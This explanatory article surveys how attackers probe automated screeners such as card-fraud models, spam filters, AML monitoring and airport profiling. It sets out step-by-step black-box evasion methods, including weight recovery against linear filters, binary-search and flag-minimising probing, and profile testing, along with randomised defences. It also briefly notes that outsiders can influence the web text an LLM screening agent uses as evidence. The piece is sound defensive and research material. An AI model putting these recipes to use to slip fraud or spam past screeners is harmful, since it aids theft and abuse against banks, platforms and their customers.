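# How adversaries probe automated screening systems to find their limits

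## How automated screening works and what an outsider can see of it

Automated screening is the use of software, called a screener, to pass, block or escalate payments, messages, accounts or files. Banks and payment firms screen for fraud and money laundering, online platforms for spam and scams, and antivirus makers for malicious programs. People could not do this work as fast. In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla reported that by March 2011 Facebook was running 25 billion checks a day and kept each check under 50 milliseconds when the user's action had to wait for the result.

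Anyone who wants to get bad items past a screener can learn about it by submitting something, watching what happens, and changing the next attempt. A probe is an input submitted at least partly to see how the screener responds (research papers usually say "query"), and feedback is whatever the sender can observe afterwards. The usual goal is evasion, which means changing a bad input so that it passes the screener but still serves its purpose. A reworded phishing message, for instance, has to keep its link. Attackers mostly have only black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see the rules or the model inside.

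### The parts of a screener

Card payments are the best-documented example. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a screener modelled on the one that the researchers' industrial partner used every day. The screener receives a payment request containing only a few facts, such as the merchant, cardholder, amount and time. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance, the spending limit and whether the card is active. The system then applies blocking rules, which are if-then statements that fraud investigators write by hand. The real rules are confidential, so the researchers made up a realistic one that denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. A payment that passes both sets of checks goes through.

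After that, the system computes features, which are numbers or labels derived from the payment and the card's history, such as average spending, the number of payments so far that day and the place of the last purchase. Scoring rules assign a risk score to certain combinations of features. In another made-up example, a payment less than an hour after one on a different continent scores 0.95. A statistical model trained on past payments labeled "genuine" or "fraudulent" then estimates the probability of fraud. The highest scores trigger alerts. Investigators phone the cardholders, label the payments and block any card that a thief has used. The firm typically retrains the model with these labels once a day.

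The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, part of an online textbook, describes a system in which the terminal checks and blocking rules run within milliseconds, before a payment is authorised. The scoring rules and model run shortly afterwards, when the bank can still block the card against further fraud. In a system like this, an outsider who sees a payment approved can't assume it has passed every check.

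Other firms assign a risk score first. Radar, the screener of the payment company Stripe, rates each payment from 0 to 99 in real time. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 75 or more means high risk by default, and Radar blocks the payment. Scores from 65 to 74 mean elevated risk; Radar lets these payments through, and on some plans the merchant can send them to a queue for manual review. Instead of blocking a payment or simply allowing it, Radar can also challenge it by requiring the buyer to pass an extra identity check. An example rule in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* requires this check for any payment above $25 whose risk level is not normal.

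A screener's decision boundary is the line between the inputs it passes and those it stops. With a single score, the boundary is a threshold, like Radar's 75, but it is often more complicated. Stein and colleagues printed a Facebook rule that moved a private message to the spam folder if it contained a link, scored above 0.41 on a classifier named "fakers" and scored above 0.74 on another named "bad_urls". A message scoring 0.95 on "fakers" but 0.70 on "bad_urls" would have reached the inbox. A model can also learn the boundary from data. A small model in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data*, trained on one week of real card payments, picked out the combination of a terminal with a recent record of fraud and more than 13 payments by the same customer in the previous 24 hours.

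Boundaries also move, so knowledge gained by probing goes out of date. Retraining shifts the boundaries, and so can the day's traffic. In the formal model of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators check a fixed number of the riskiest payments each day, so whether a payment raises an alert depends partly on what else came in. The researchers concede that real systems raise alerts as payments arrive, without ranking the whole day first.

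### Why the threshold cannot simply be tightened

Suppose a bank screens a million transactions a day and 100 of them are fraudulent, which is roughly realistic. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), puts fraud at 0.014% to 0.016% of the number of payments made with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or about 150 in a million.

If the screener has a false alarm rate of 1%, it wrongly stops one honest payment in a hundred, or about 10,000 of the 999,900 honest payments made each day. Even if it also catches all 100 frauds, only about one stopped payment in a hundred is fraudulent.

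Tightening makes this worse. Say the current threshold catches 80 of the 100 frauds, and a stricter one would catch 90 but double the false alarm rate to 2%. The bank stops ten more frauds and turns away another 10,000 honest customers, a thousand for each extra fraud. (These rates are invented, but with so few frauds in the stream any plausible ones give a similar picture.)

Handing doubtful cases to people helps only up to a point. Investigators can check few alerts a day, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that they may start ignoring alerts when too many are false. Anti-money-laundering teams have the same problem on a larger scale. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) cites industry analyses and interview studies in which large numbers of alerts rarely lead to a report of suspicious activity, though analysts spend time reviewing and documenting each one.

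The choice of threshold is thus partly commercial. The options in Stripe's *Radar risk settings* run from "Maximize protection" to "Maximize revenue". The choice also depends on speed. Stein and colleagues preferred a 2% false alarm rate today, when an attack has reached 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it has reached 100,000. Whichever threshold a company chooses, some bad inputs will pass because blocking them would also block too many good ones, and probers look for those inputs.

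### What the sender can observe

An immediate decline or a later removal notice shows the sender only that the item was rejected. A score is much more useful, since a fall from 90 to 80 shows that the last change helped even though Radar would still block the payment. A written reason helps identify the feature responsible. A delay suggests that the item is under review. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because the item may have passed or the screener may have blocked it without notice.

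Stripe's merchants can see a payment's risk level, the reason for a block and, on some plans, the score, but their customers should see far less. Stripe instructs merchants to show only a generic decline when the reason is suspected fraud, a lost or stolen card, or a match on a block list. A wrong security code, an expired card or a lack of funds has its own decline code, so that an honest customer can fix the problem. A thief who receives one of these more specific answers also learns something about the card, though not necessarily about the fraud model.

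A buyer who gets a generic decline also cannot tell whether Radar or the bank that issued the card refused the payment. The bank runs its own automated checks and returns its own response code, as Stripe's *Declines* explains, and the generic code covers both a bank's unexplained refusal and a block by Radar. Retrying may not help either, because when a merchant applies a custom rule to only a share of matching payments, Radar gives every retry of the same transaction the same outcome.

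Outsiders can see much less of anti-money-laundering controls. Banks usually monitor transactions after the money has moved, and when the system raises an alert, an analyst decides whether to dismiss it, keep watching or escalate. Most countries forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them. A launderer may notice only a held transfer, a question about the source of funds or, much later, a closed account.

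Platforms vary most in the feedback they give, and in Europe the law now requires some of it. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, obliges a platform to give users a statement of reasons no later than the day it restricts their content. Restrictions include demoting a post as well as removing it. The duty does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, so platforms can restrict bulk spam without telling the spammer. In 2011, Facebook was already hiding messages from suspected phishing accounts from everyone except the accounts that sent them, a practice known as silent enforcement.

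Outsiders can see far more of antivirus software than of money-laundering controls, because it runs on the customer's own computer and a malware author can be a customer.

| Field | How soon the sender learns the result | How clear the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Seconds for a decline, longer for a blocked card | Plain yes or no, with suspicion of fraud hidden behind a generic message |
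| Laundering controls | Days to months, or never | Poor: the sender has to guess from delays, questions and closures |
| Platform moderation | Anywhere from at once to never | From a written reason to complete silence |
| Antivirus | Usually seconds, on a machine the author controls | Plain, often with a name for the detected threat |

The fields also differ in what the sender loses when the screener flags a probe (classifies it as bad). The sender may lose a card, an account or nothing.

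### Three aims of probing, and how it differs from poisoning

Probing can serve three aims that need very different amounts of feedback. The simplest is to find one input that passes. In the textbook model above, which has a limit of 13 payments in a day at a suspect terminal, a thief who happens to make five payments gets through without needing to know that the limit exists. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes a brute-force version in which fraudsters collect many stolen cards and use some of them to find out which payments the model classifies as genuine. The bank will block some of the cards, but with enough of them the fraudsters might get past a screener that is not state of the art.

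To map the whole boundary here, an attacker would have to learn both of the model's cut-offs and that only the combination triggers an alert. Many laboratory attacks that use only pass-or-stop decisions attempt less. They follow a short stretch of the boundary to find a passing input close to the one the attacker started with.

The remaining aim is to copy the model. The attacker sends many probes, trains a private surrogate model on the answers, and then practises on it, where failures have no consequences. The copy can be rough, because an input that fools one model will often fool another. Fraud screening is harder to copy. Lunghi and colleagues point out that its features depend on each account's past use, so the same payment can look normal on one card and suspicious on another. An attacker who cannot see the cardholder's history therefore does not know all of the model's inputs.

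Unlike probing, which leaves the screener unchanged, poisoning corrupts the data the screener learns from in order to change its later decisions. Lunghi and colleagues consider this very hard in card fraud, because outsiders generally cannot reach the training data and even a large group of fraudsters could hardly submit enough payments to matter among the huge number a bank processes.

Probing can also slightly corrupt the data a system learns from. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' system, a payment that nobody disputes within a set period, such as a month, enters the training data as genuine. A successful probe on a card whose owner never checks the statement therefore adds a fraudulent payment labelled as genuine. Platforms are probably more exposed, since they learn from user reports, which anyone with an account can file. Stein and colleagues saw attackers trying to manipulate those reports,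 and Facebook responded by limiting how many a user could file and by weighing each reporter's reputation.

### AI screening agents

The models described so far are fixed classifiers, which compute the same features for every input and return a score in a single pass. An AI screening agent is built on a language model and can gather evidence with tools, reason over several steps and write an explanation of its verdict.

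A monitoring rule might flag a café for making six cash deposits of about $9,000 in two weeks. The pattern could be structuring, which means splitting cash into amounts small enough that the bank doesn't have to report them. A fixed classifier would only give the alert a score, such as 0.8. An agent can open the customer's file, pull a year of transactions and look up the bank's guidance on structuring. If the café deposits similar amounts every December, the agent may recommend dismissing the alert and cite the records that support this. If the café sent the money to a new foreign account each evening, the agent would recommend escalation.

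*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sketches an agent of roughly this kind as an illustration. The agent may read case data, query transactions, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but an analyst must approve, and the agent may not close a case, freeze an account or contact the customer. A single invented fact in its narrative counts as a failure. A classifier can have more power than an agent. On the paper's proposed autonomy scale, a card-fraud model that declines payments in milliseconds ranks above an agent that closes low-scoring alerts with a written rationale, because no person is involved when the card model makes its decision.

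Agents differ in how freely they investigate. The system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which handles computer-security alerts, requests evidence turn by turn until it reaches a verdict or uses up its budget, when it must decide on the evidence it has. It can therefore consult different records for two similar alerts. The agent in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) follows a more fixed procedure. It searches the web for a customer's name, reads the top ten results and answers three set questions: whether the page is about this person, how negative it is and how risky the activity it describes is. It then gives a score from 0 to 1 with a written justification. Across three language models, people under US sanctions averaged between 0.73 and 0.86, while computer scientists with long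 publication records stayed below 0.03. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on what the search engine returns, which search-engine optimisation affects. Outsiders therefore write some of the text the agent uses as evidence, and can raise its search ranking.

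## How many attempts it takes, in theory, to find a screener's limits

Suppose an attacker can submit items to a screener and learns only whether each one passes. Theorists have asked since 2005 how many probes that attacker needs, and their answers range from about ten to more than anyone could ever send. Lowd and Meek first stated the problem precisely in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), with spam filters in mind.

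### What the attacker is looking for

In Lowd and Meek's setting, an item is a list of features, such as the words in an email. The screener stops some combinations of feature values and passes the rest. The attacker knows which features the screener uses, may submit any combination, and starts with one item that the screener stops and one that it passes. For a spammer, these could be the spam message and an ordinary email.

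So finding something that passes isn't hard. The hard part is finding something that passes and still sells the product. Lowd and Meek express this with a cost function, which measures how far an item x is from the item y that the attacker would most like to send:

cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Deleting the product's name from a sales email would hurt the spammer more than deleting most other words, so the name has a larger aᵢ. The attacker wants the passing item with the lowest cost or, failing that, one whose cost is at most k times as high, for some small factor k. Lowd and Meek called this task adversarial classifier reverse engineering.

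A search counts as efficient if the number of probes is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the numbers involved. With 100 features, a search that takes n² probes needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. Some screeners require an exponential search. If a screener passes exactly two messages and the attacker already has the less useful one, finding the other takes either a lucky guess or a search through an exponential number of combinations.

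### Linear screeners

A linear screener multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and stops the item if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters worked this way in 2005. Lowd and Meek proved that when the features vary continuously, as amounts and times do, an attacker can efficiently find a change that gets the item through and is at most 1 + ε times as large as the smallest one that would work, for any ε above zero. With ε = 0.1, the change is at most 10% larger than necessary. The method has four steps.

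1. Turn the stopped item into the passing one, one feature at a time, and probe after each change. At some point the verdict flips, so the feature changed last must carry some weight. With n features this takes at most n probes.
2. Adjust that feature by binary search, halving the remaining interval with each probe, until the item passes by a hair. Then move the feature one more unit into the passing side, which gives the item a known margin.
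3. From there, change each of the other features on its own until the screener stops the item. The distance gives the feature's weight. If it takes four units to use up the margin that one unit of the first feature created, the weight is a quarter as large. The attacker doubles the change until the verdict flips and then narrows it down by binary search, so each feature needs few probes.
4. Go back to the ideal item, pick the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and change only that one until the item passes.

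A thief can get past a linear screener at the lowest cost by changing a single feature, because a point removed through one feature counts the same as a point removed through any other. Say a stolen-card payment is 12 points over the threshold. Each $100 cut from the amount removes 2 points, and each day of waiting removes 3 points but costs the thief only $30 in lost opportunity. Removing all 12 points costs $120 by waiting four days and $600 by cutting the amount. Any mixture of the two costs more than $120, since each point costs $50 to remove by cutting the amount and $10 by waiting.

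Words are harder, because a word is either in the message or not, so the attacker cannot approach the boundary in small steps. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means most computer scientists believe the problem has no fast general solution. The attacker can still find a message that gets past the screener with at most twice the minimum number of word changes, provided that the screener is linear and every added or removed word counts equally.

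The attacker starts from the passing message and counts how many changes separate it from the ideal spam. They then try to undo one change, or to replace two changes with a single different one, and keep the edit if the message still passes. The search ends when no such edit works. The final message then has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If another passing message had fewer than half as many, its most helpful change would help more than the two least helpful changes in the final message combined, and a swap would still be possible.

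### The spam-filter test

Lowd and Meek tried the word-swapping method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which calculate their weights differently. They had trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could change only the words on a given list. The researchers ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

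| Filter | Words the spammer could change | Median changes to the message | Median probes | Most probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
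| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In the typical run, the spammer disguised messages using at most 17% more changes than necessary. The worst run took 50% more, still well below the theoretical limit of 100%. A short word list was nearly as useful as a whole dictionary and needed about a tenth of the probes.

Sending 9,000 test emails is a lot of work for one message, but the spammer can then send the result to millions of people. On their conference poster, Lowd and Meek called the number of queries reasonable and suggested sending them in parallel. They also said they had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and that a spammer who knew something about email could manage with far fewer probes. The numbers are therefore better read as what a patient attacker with no special knowledge would need than as a minimum.

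### Evading a boundary without mapping it

The four-step method works out every weight that matters, so it comes close to copying the whole screener. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an adversary can evade a screener without learning that much. It studied screeners whose stopped items or passed items form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, so a solid ball is convex and a ring isn't. For example, a system that passes any account whose behaviour is within a certain distance of normal has a convex set of passed items. With a linear screener, both the stopped and the passed items form convex sets.

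Nelson and colleagues cite a 2009 proof that the number of probes needed to map a convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features. An attacker who only wants to evade the screener needs just one item that passes and is close to what they originally wanted to send, so they don't have to map the whole boundary.

Their simplest method applies when the stopped items form the convex set. The attacker picks a total amount of change and applies all of it to one feature at a time, once upwards and once downwards, which takes 2D probes for D features. If the screener stops all of them, convexity guarantees that it also stops every item made by splitting that amount among several features, so no change of that size or smaller can pass. The attacker then tries a larger amount. If any probe passes, the attacker tries a smaller amount instead. Repeating this as a binary search approaches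 the smallest change that gets an item past the screener.

Suppose there are 100 features and the attacker starts out knowing only that the lowest cost is between $1 and $1,000. Seven rounds of binary search are enough to get within 10% of it, which takes at most 1,400 probes. In general, the number of probes grows in proportion to L × D, where L is the number of rounds and D is the number of features. A refined version needs on the order of L + √L × D probes, but it saves probes only when the attacker wants high precision. No method can use fewer than roughly L + D.

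The result is much weaker when the passed items form the convex set, as in the system that looks for abnormal accounts. The passing item closest to what the adversary wants may then combine small changes to many features. Nelson and colleagues' best method needs on the order of D⁵ probes, which is still polynomial but comes to about ten billion for 100 features.

How the attacker measures an item's distance from the ideal one matters as much as the shape of the boundary. The figure of 1,400 probes applies when the attacker adds up the separate distances for each feature. If the attacker uses straight-line distance instead, and the stopped items form the convex set, Nelson and colleagues prove that any method needs exponentially many probes in the worst case. Their formula gives more than 10³⁷ probes to get within 10% of the minimum distance with 100 features. For an attacker who accepts twice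 the minimum distance, the lower bound falls to about 1.3 million.

A defender would most like to know the minimum number of probes an attack needs. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, derived such a minimum from how unpredictable the screener's boundary is. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training method and the kind of data, but not the training examples. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so if any one plan of attack would work against only one in a thousand of the screeners that training could have produced, the attacker needs about ten probes to choose the right plan. For a screener that copies the verdict of the most similar past example, they showed that on a simple artificial task the number of probes must grow in proportion to the number of training examples.

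But the attacker in that proof wants a plan that works on a large share of all items. A thief trying to get one fraudulent payment through may need far fewer probes, so the bound gives a bank more assurance against widespread evasion than against a single fraud.

### When a flagged probe costs more

All these results count every probe alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this is the wrong measure for security systems, where a flagged probe can cost the sender an account and a passing one costs almost nothing. They price an attack like this:

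cost = (total probes × base cost) + (flagged probes × extra cost of a flag)

The total includes the flagged probes, so the sender pays both amounts for each of those.

In a simple example, a screener stops every payment above a secret limit, which is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 steps of $10. An attacker can find the limit by binary search, which starts in the middle, at about $5,120, and halves the range with each probe. This always takes 10 probes, and the screener flags about half of them. The attacker could instead try $10, then $20, and so on until the screener stops a payment. That takes about 512 probes on average, but only one is flagged. A compromise is to raise the amount in steps of $320 until the first flag, go back to the last amount that passed, and continue from there in steps of $10. This takes about 33 probes, of which about 2 are flagged.

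With a base cost of 1 per probe, the average prices are as follows (the cheapest in each column is in bold).

| Method | Probes | Flagged | Cost if a flag costs 1 | Cost if a flag costs 100 | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 5 | **15** | 510 | 5,010 |
| Two-stage climb | 33 | 2 | 35 | **233** | 2,033 |
| Climb from below | 512 | 1 | 513 | 612 | **1,512** |

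The two-stage climb becomes cheaper than binary search once a flag costs about 8 times as much as a probe, and the plain climb becomes cheapest at about 480 times. Debenedetti and colleagues, who used searches of this kind in laboratory attacks on image classifiers, estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flag costs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary post. Facebook, for example, restricted an account for a day after seven violations but let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is an educated guess, and it assumes that setting up new accounts is the attacker's main expense.

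On the same assumption, passing probes can use up more accounts than flagged ones. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that some attacks designed to avoid flags send about a million passing probes for every 100 flagged ones. If a platform suspends an account after 10 violations, the 100 flagged probes use up 10 accounts. If it also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, and the attacker opens a new account on reaching that limit, the million passing probes use up about 400.

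Salmani and colleagues propose a single rule for any penalty on flagged probes. If a flagged probe counts as c passing ones, the attacker splits the remaining range 1 to c, with the smaller part at the safe end, and probes at the split. With c = 1 this is binary search, and with a very large c it becomes the climb from below. They prove an upper bound on the rule's total but not that the rule achieves the lowest possible total, and sometimes it doesn't. In the secret-limit example with c = 100, its total averages about 260, more than that of the two-stage climb.

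An attacker may also settle for less precision by stopping after the first stage of the two-stage climb, which takes about 16 probes and one flag and locates the limit to within $320. If one flag counts as much as 1,000 probes, the total is equivalent to about 1,016 probes, a third less than the full climb. The attacker then gives up at most $320 on each later payment, which may be worthwhile if there are only a few.

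The formula also suggests that attackers in different fields should probe differently. A malware author who can test files on a private computer without the antivirus company seeing the results loses nothing when the software detects one, so binary search makes sense. A card thief who loses a card with every flag should start with small amounts.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The proofs assume that the screener stays the same throughout the attack. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowledge gained against today's filter would help against a retrained one. Methods that trigger fewer flags are the most vulnerable to retraining because they are slow. Binary search could finish in minutes, but a thief who works upward at 20 probes a day needs almost a month on average to find the secret limit, and a bank that retrains its model every day may have moved the limit many times by then.

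In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues describe a drawback of retraining a screener on the attacker's own probes. If the screener learns to treat everything the attacker sent as bad, it may block the attack, but it will also stop more honest customers, because some of those probes looked just like honest items. The paper leaves open whether the attacker or the screener would win.

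The proofs also assume that every answer is correct. In practice, a bank may decline a payment for reasons unrelated to the secret limit, such as a lack of funds. If one answer in ten is wrong, all ten steps of a binary search come out right only about 35% of the time. Sending each probe five times, for 50 in total, and taking the majority answer raises this to about 92%. But the repeats help only if the errors are independent, so they don't help against a screener that gives the same answer to every retry, as Stripe's does for some rules.

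Climbing from below is much more vulnerable to random declines. If the screener randomly declines only 1% of legitimate-looking payments, the thief will on average hit a false decline after 100 steps, and may conclude that the limit is about $1,000 when it is really $5,000 or more. Checking each decline with another probe avoids this mistake but leads to extra flags whenever the decline was real. A screener could deliberately randomise its decisions, though Nelson and colleagues did not know whether this provably raises the number of probes an attacker needs.

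The theory counts probes but ignores how long each answer takes. In binary search, each probe depends on the previous answer, so if answers take a month, as they can with money-laundering controls, ten probes take ten months. The attacker could find the secret limit faster by submitting the 31 coarse amounts together, then 31 fine ones. That would take two months, but the screener would flag about 31 probes instead of 5.

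Screeners can also give more feedback than the theory assumes. The standard assumption is still a yes-or-no answer; in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), for example, the attacker sees only the label that the model ranks first. Nelson and colleagues note that if a linear screener gave out its score, an attacker could work out every weight from D + 1 probes by solving a set of equations. For 100 features that is 101 probes, none of which would have to pass. This is a strong reason to keep scores from customers.

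The least realistic assumption may be that the attacker can submit any combination of features. A spammer has to send an actual email, and it may be difficult to write one with exactly the features the search requires. This was a problem even in Lowd and Meek's own test, where the spammer could edit only the body of the message. The attack failed at its first step in 16.3% of the runs against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% of those against the maximum-entropy filter, because no change to the body flipped the verdict. The probe counts in the table exclude those runs. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could probably avoid this failure by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails. A card thief has fewer options, because the thief cannot change the cardholder's history.

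## What game theory says about secret rules and random checks

A card thief who cannot change one cardholder's history can still try a different card. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that a terrorist group could similarly defeat a secret passenger profile by sending its members on harmless flights and noting which of them security staff never picked out. They were writing about CAPS, a system that US airports introduced in 1999 to choose passengers for extra scrutiny.

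### Finding the member whom a profile misses

CAPS scored passengers against a secret profile and flagged those with the highest scores on each flight, plus a few at random. Flagged passengers could usually tell, because staff unpacked their bags or questioned them. If a member of a group planning an attack flew several times without extra scrutiny, that person probably had a low score, and the group could choose them to carry out the attack.

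Chakrabarti and Strauss compared two airports that can each search 8% of passengers thoroughly. One picks all 8% at random, and the other picks 6% by profile and 2% at random. They assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and the ordinary check 25%. The airport that picks at random catches 29% of attackers. The airport that uses profiling catches 26% of attackers whom the profile never flags, because they face a thorough search only 2% of the time.

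When attackers use test flights, profiling catches only slightly fewer of them than random search would, but far fewer than it would if they hadn't tested the profile. If the profile flagged half of untested attackers (an invented figure), the airport would catch 51% of them, and test flights would cut this to 26%.

One uneventful flight is weak evidence that a passenger will avoid being flagged again, because the system compares each passenger's score with those of the others on board. The researchers therefore simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several distributions of scores. When the group required four unflagged flights before an attack, the profile did worse than random selection, and after six it was useless. A more accurate profile hardly changed these numbers, though the group would have to test more members before finding one who passed.

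The argument depends on three assumptions: the profile stays the same between the test flights and the attack, a flagged test passenger loses nothing because there is no weapon to find, and the group never runs out of members. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, questioned the last. If a profile flags each member with 90% probability, independently of the others, a group of 5 has a 41% chance of including someone who passes, and a group of 30 has a 96% chance. But the ratings may not be independent, because intelligence services may know that the members are connected. A fraud ring with 30 accounts has the same weakness if all the accounts share one phone.

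Martonosi and Barnett also showed that probing can deter an attacker. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of being flagged by the system and will go ahead only if the chance of success is at least 25%. The thorough search given to flagged people catches 85% of attacks, and the ordinary check catches 20%. Without probing, the attacker has a 41% chance of success and goes ahead. An attacker who takes a test flight first and is flagged gives up, because the chance of success is then only 15%. An attacker who isn't flagged goes ahead and succeeds 80% of the time, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 32%.

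This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the group has two members whom the system rates independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the overall chance of success rises to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett note that similar examples for groups are possible but would need different numbers. Deterrence also matters less when failure has minor consequences. Someone who risks losing only a stolen card may go ahead with a 1% chance of success.

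Both papers recommend improving the check everyone goes through. In Martonosi and Barnett's example, making both checks ten points better at detection lowers the attacker's chance of success from 41% to 31%. Making the profile ten points better at flagging attackers lowers it only to 34.5%, and the attacking group can undo that gain by probing.

### Why a random rule can beat any fixed one

Game theorists model screening as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and picks the best response. The model suits screening because a screener runs every day and an attacker can study it before acting. In the standard version, the attacker knows the screener's whole strategy but not how the next random draw will come out.

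Suppose a bank's staff can review only one of two kinds of payment each day, and a review always catches fraud. A thief who makes one payment a day would earn $9,000 from an undetected fraud of the first kind and $3,000 from one of the second.

| The bank's rule | The thief's best choice | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always review the $9,000 kind | $3,000 kind | $3,000 |
| Always review the $3,000 kind | $9,000 kind | $9,000 |
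| Toss a fair coin each day | $9,000 kind | $4,500 |
| Review the $9,000 kind with 75% probability | Either | $2,250 |

A fixed rule always leaves one kind of payment unchecked, and a thief who finds out which one always succeeds. The 75% rule works best because the thief can expect the same $2,250 on average from either kind, whether as a quarter of $9,000 or three quarters of $3,000. Random checks also need the right odds, since the coin toss does worse than the better fixed rule. The bank could publish the 75% figure without losing anything, as long as nobody can predict the day's draw.

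Sometimes the defender even gains by making its strategy public. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues give a small example in which the defender chooses A or B and the attacker chooses C or D. Each cell shows the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Attacker chooses C | Attacker chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Defender chooses A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender chooses B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

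If the defender and attacker choose at the same time, the defender does better with A whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and picks C, so the defender gets 2. If the defender commits to B in advance, the attacker switches to D and the defender gets 3. If the defender commits to a coin toss between A and B, the attacker still prefers D, and the defender averages 3.5. Commitment brings these gains only if the attacker knows about it and believes it.

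### Randomising when the attacker can copy the classifier

Attackers may also be able to copy screeners that learn from data. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a certain type of classifier, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a copy, as accurate as the attacker likes. The attacker applies the same kind of learning method to ordinary inputs, using the screener's verdicts as labels. The attacker's task is in one way easier than the defender's. The screener is itself a classifier of that type, so a perfect match is certain to exist, but there may be no such classifier that separates good from bad perfectly.

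The theorem covers every learnable type of classifier, whereas earlier proofs covered only linear and convex ones. But it guarantees only that the copy matches the screener's decisions on nearly all typical inputs. The exceptions may lie close to the decision boundary, where an evader most needs the copy to be accurate. The attacker must also be able to see the features the screener uses, which a card thief usually can't.

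A screener can make itself harder to copy by switching at random between two classifiers. If the two disagree on 10% of inputs and the screener uses each half the time, even the attacker's best copy gets 5% of the verdicts wrong. Vorobeychik and Li tested this on Enron emails, with two classifiers that each used half of the features. Switching made the copies less accurate, but the benefit faded as the screener's training set grew, because the two classifiers became more alike.

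They then asked how often a defender should use each classifier. The answer depends on the attack:

- **Targeted attacks.** The attacker crafts one input to get past one of the classifiers. The defender should use each classifier half the time, however accurate they are.
- **Indiscriminate attacks.** The attacker tampers with a broad class of inputs, as bulk spammers do. The defender should usually stick with the more accurate classifier, because the attack does much the same damage to either, and switching only adds mistakes.

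Even against targeted attacks, choosing between two classifiers at random, with equal odds, can help very little. An input that beats one classifier fails only if the screener uses the other and the two disagree. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, the attacker still succeeds 95% of the time. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4%, which leaves the attacker with at least a 98% chance. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that randomizing between more accurate classifiers gives less protection because they are more alike, though they don't recommend using less accurate ones.

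In the model, the attacker also gets only one try. In practice, someone who resends a blocked item may get a new random choice of classifier, unless the screener gives every retry the same outcome. An attacker who finds an input that beats both classifiers will always succeed. A bank would have to weigh these modest benefits against the honest customers it turns away. If the second classifier's false alarm rate were one point higher, using it half the time would stop another 5,000 honest payments in every million. Another way to make an attacker's copy less useful is to replace the classifier at regular intervals, which researchers have tested in simulation.

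### Random checks in practice

One of the best-documented uses of a Stackelberg model is at Los Angeles International Airport. In August 2007 the airport's police began using a program called ARMOR to schedule vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November they added dog patrols in the terminals. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR the police ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence, so a patient observer could predict where the next one would be.

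ARMOR treats the police as the leader. It starts from estimates of what each side would gain or lose if an attacker chose one road while the police guarded certain others. The estimates vary with the kind of attacker, the traffic and the value of the target. ARMOR calculates the best probability for each combination of checkpoints, then uses those probabilities to draw the schedule at random. Pita and colleagues illustrate this with two checkpoints and three roads, one of which matters much less than the others. The police might guard the two important roads together 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time.

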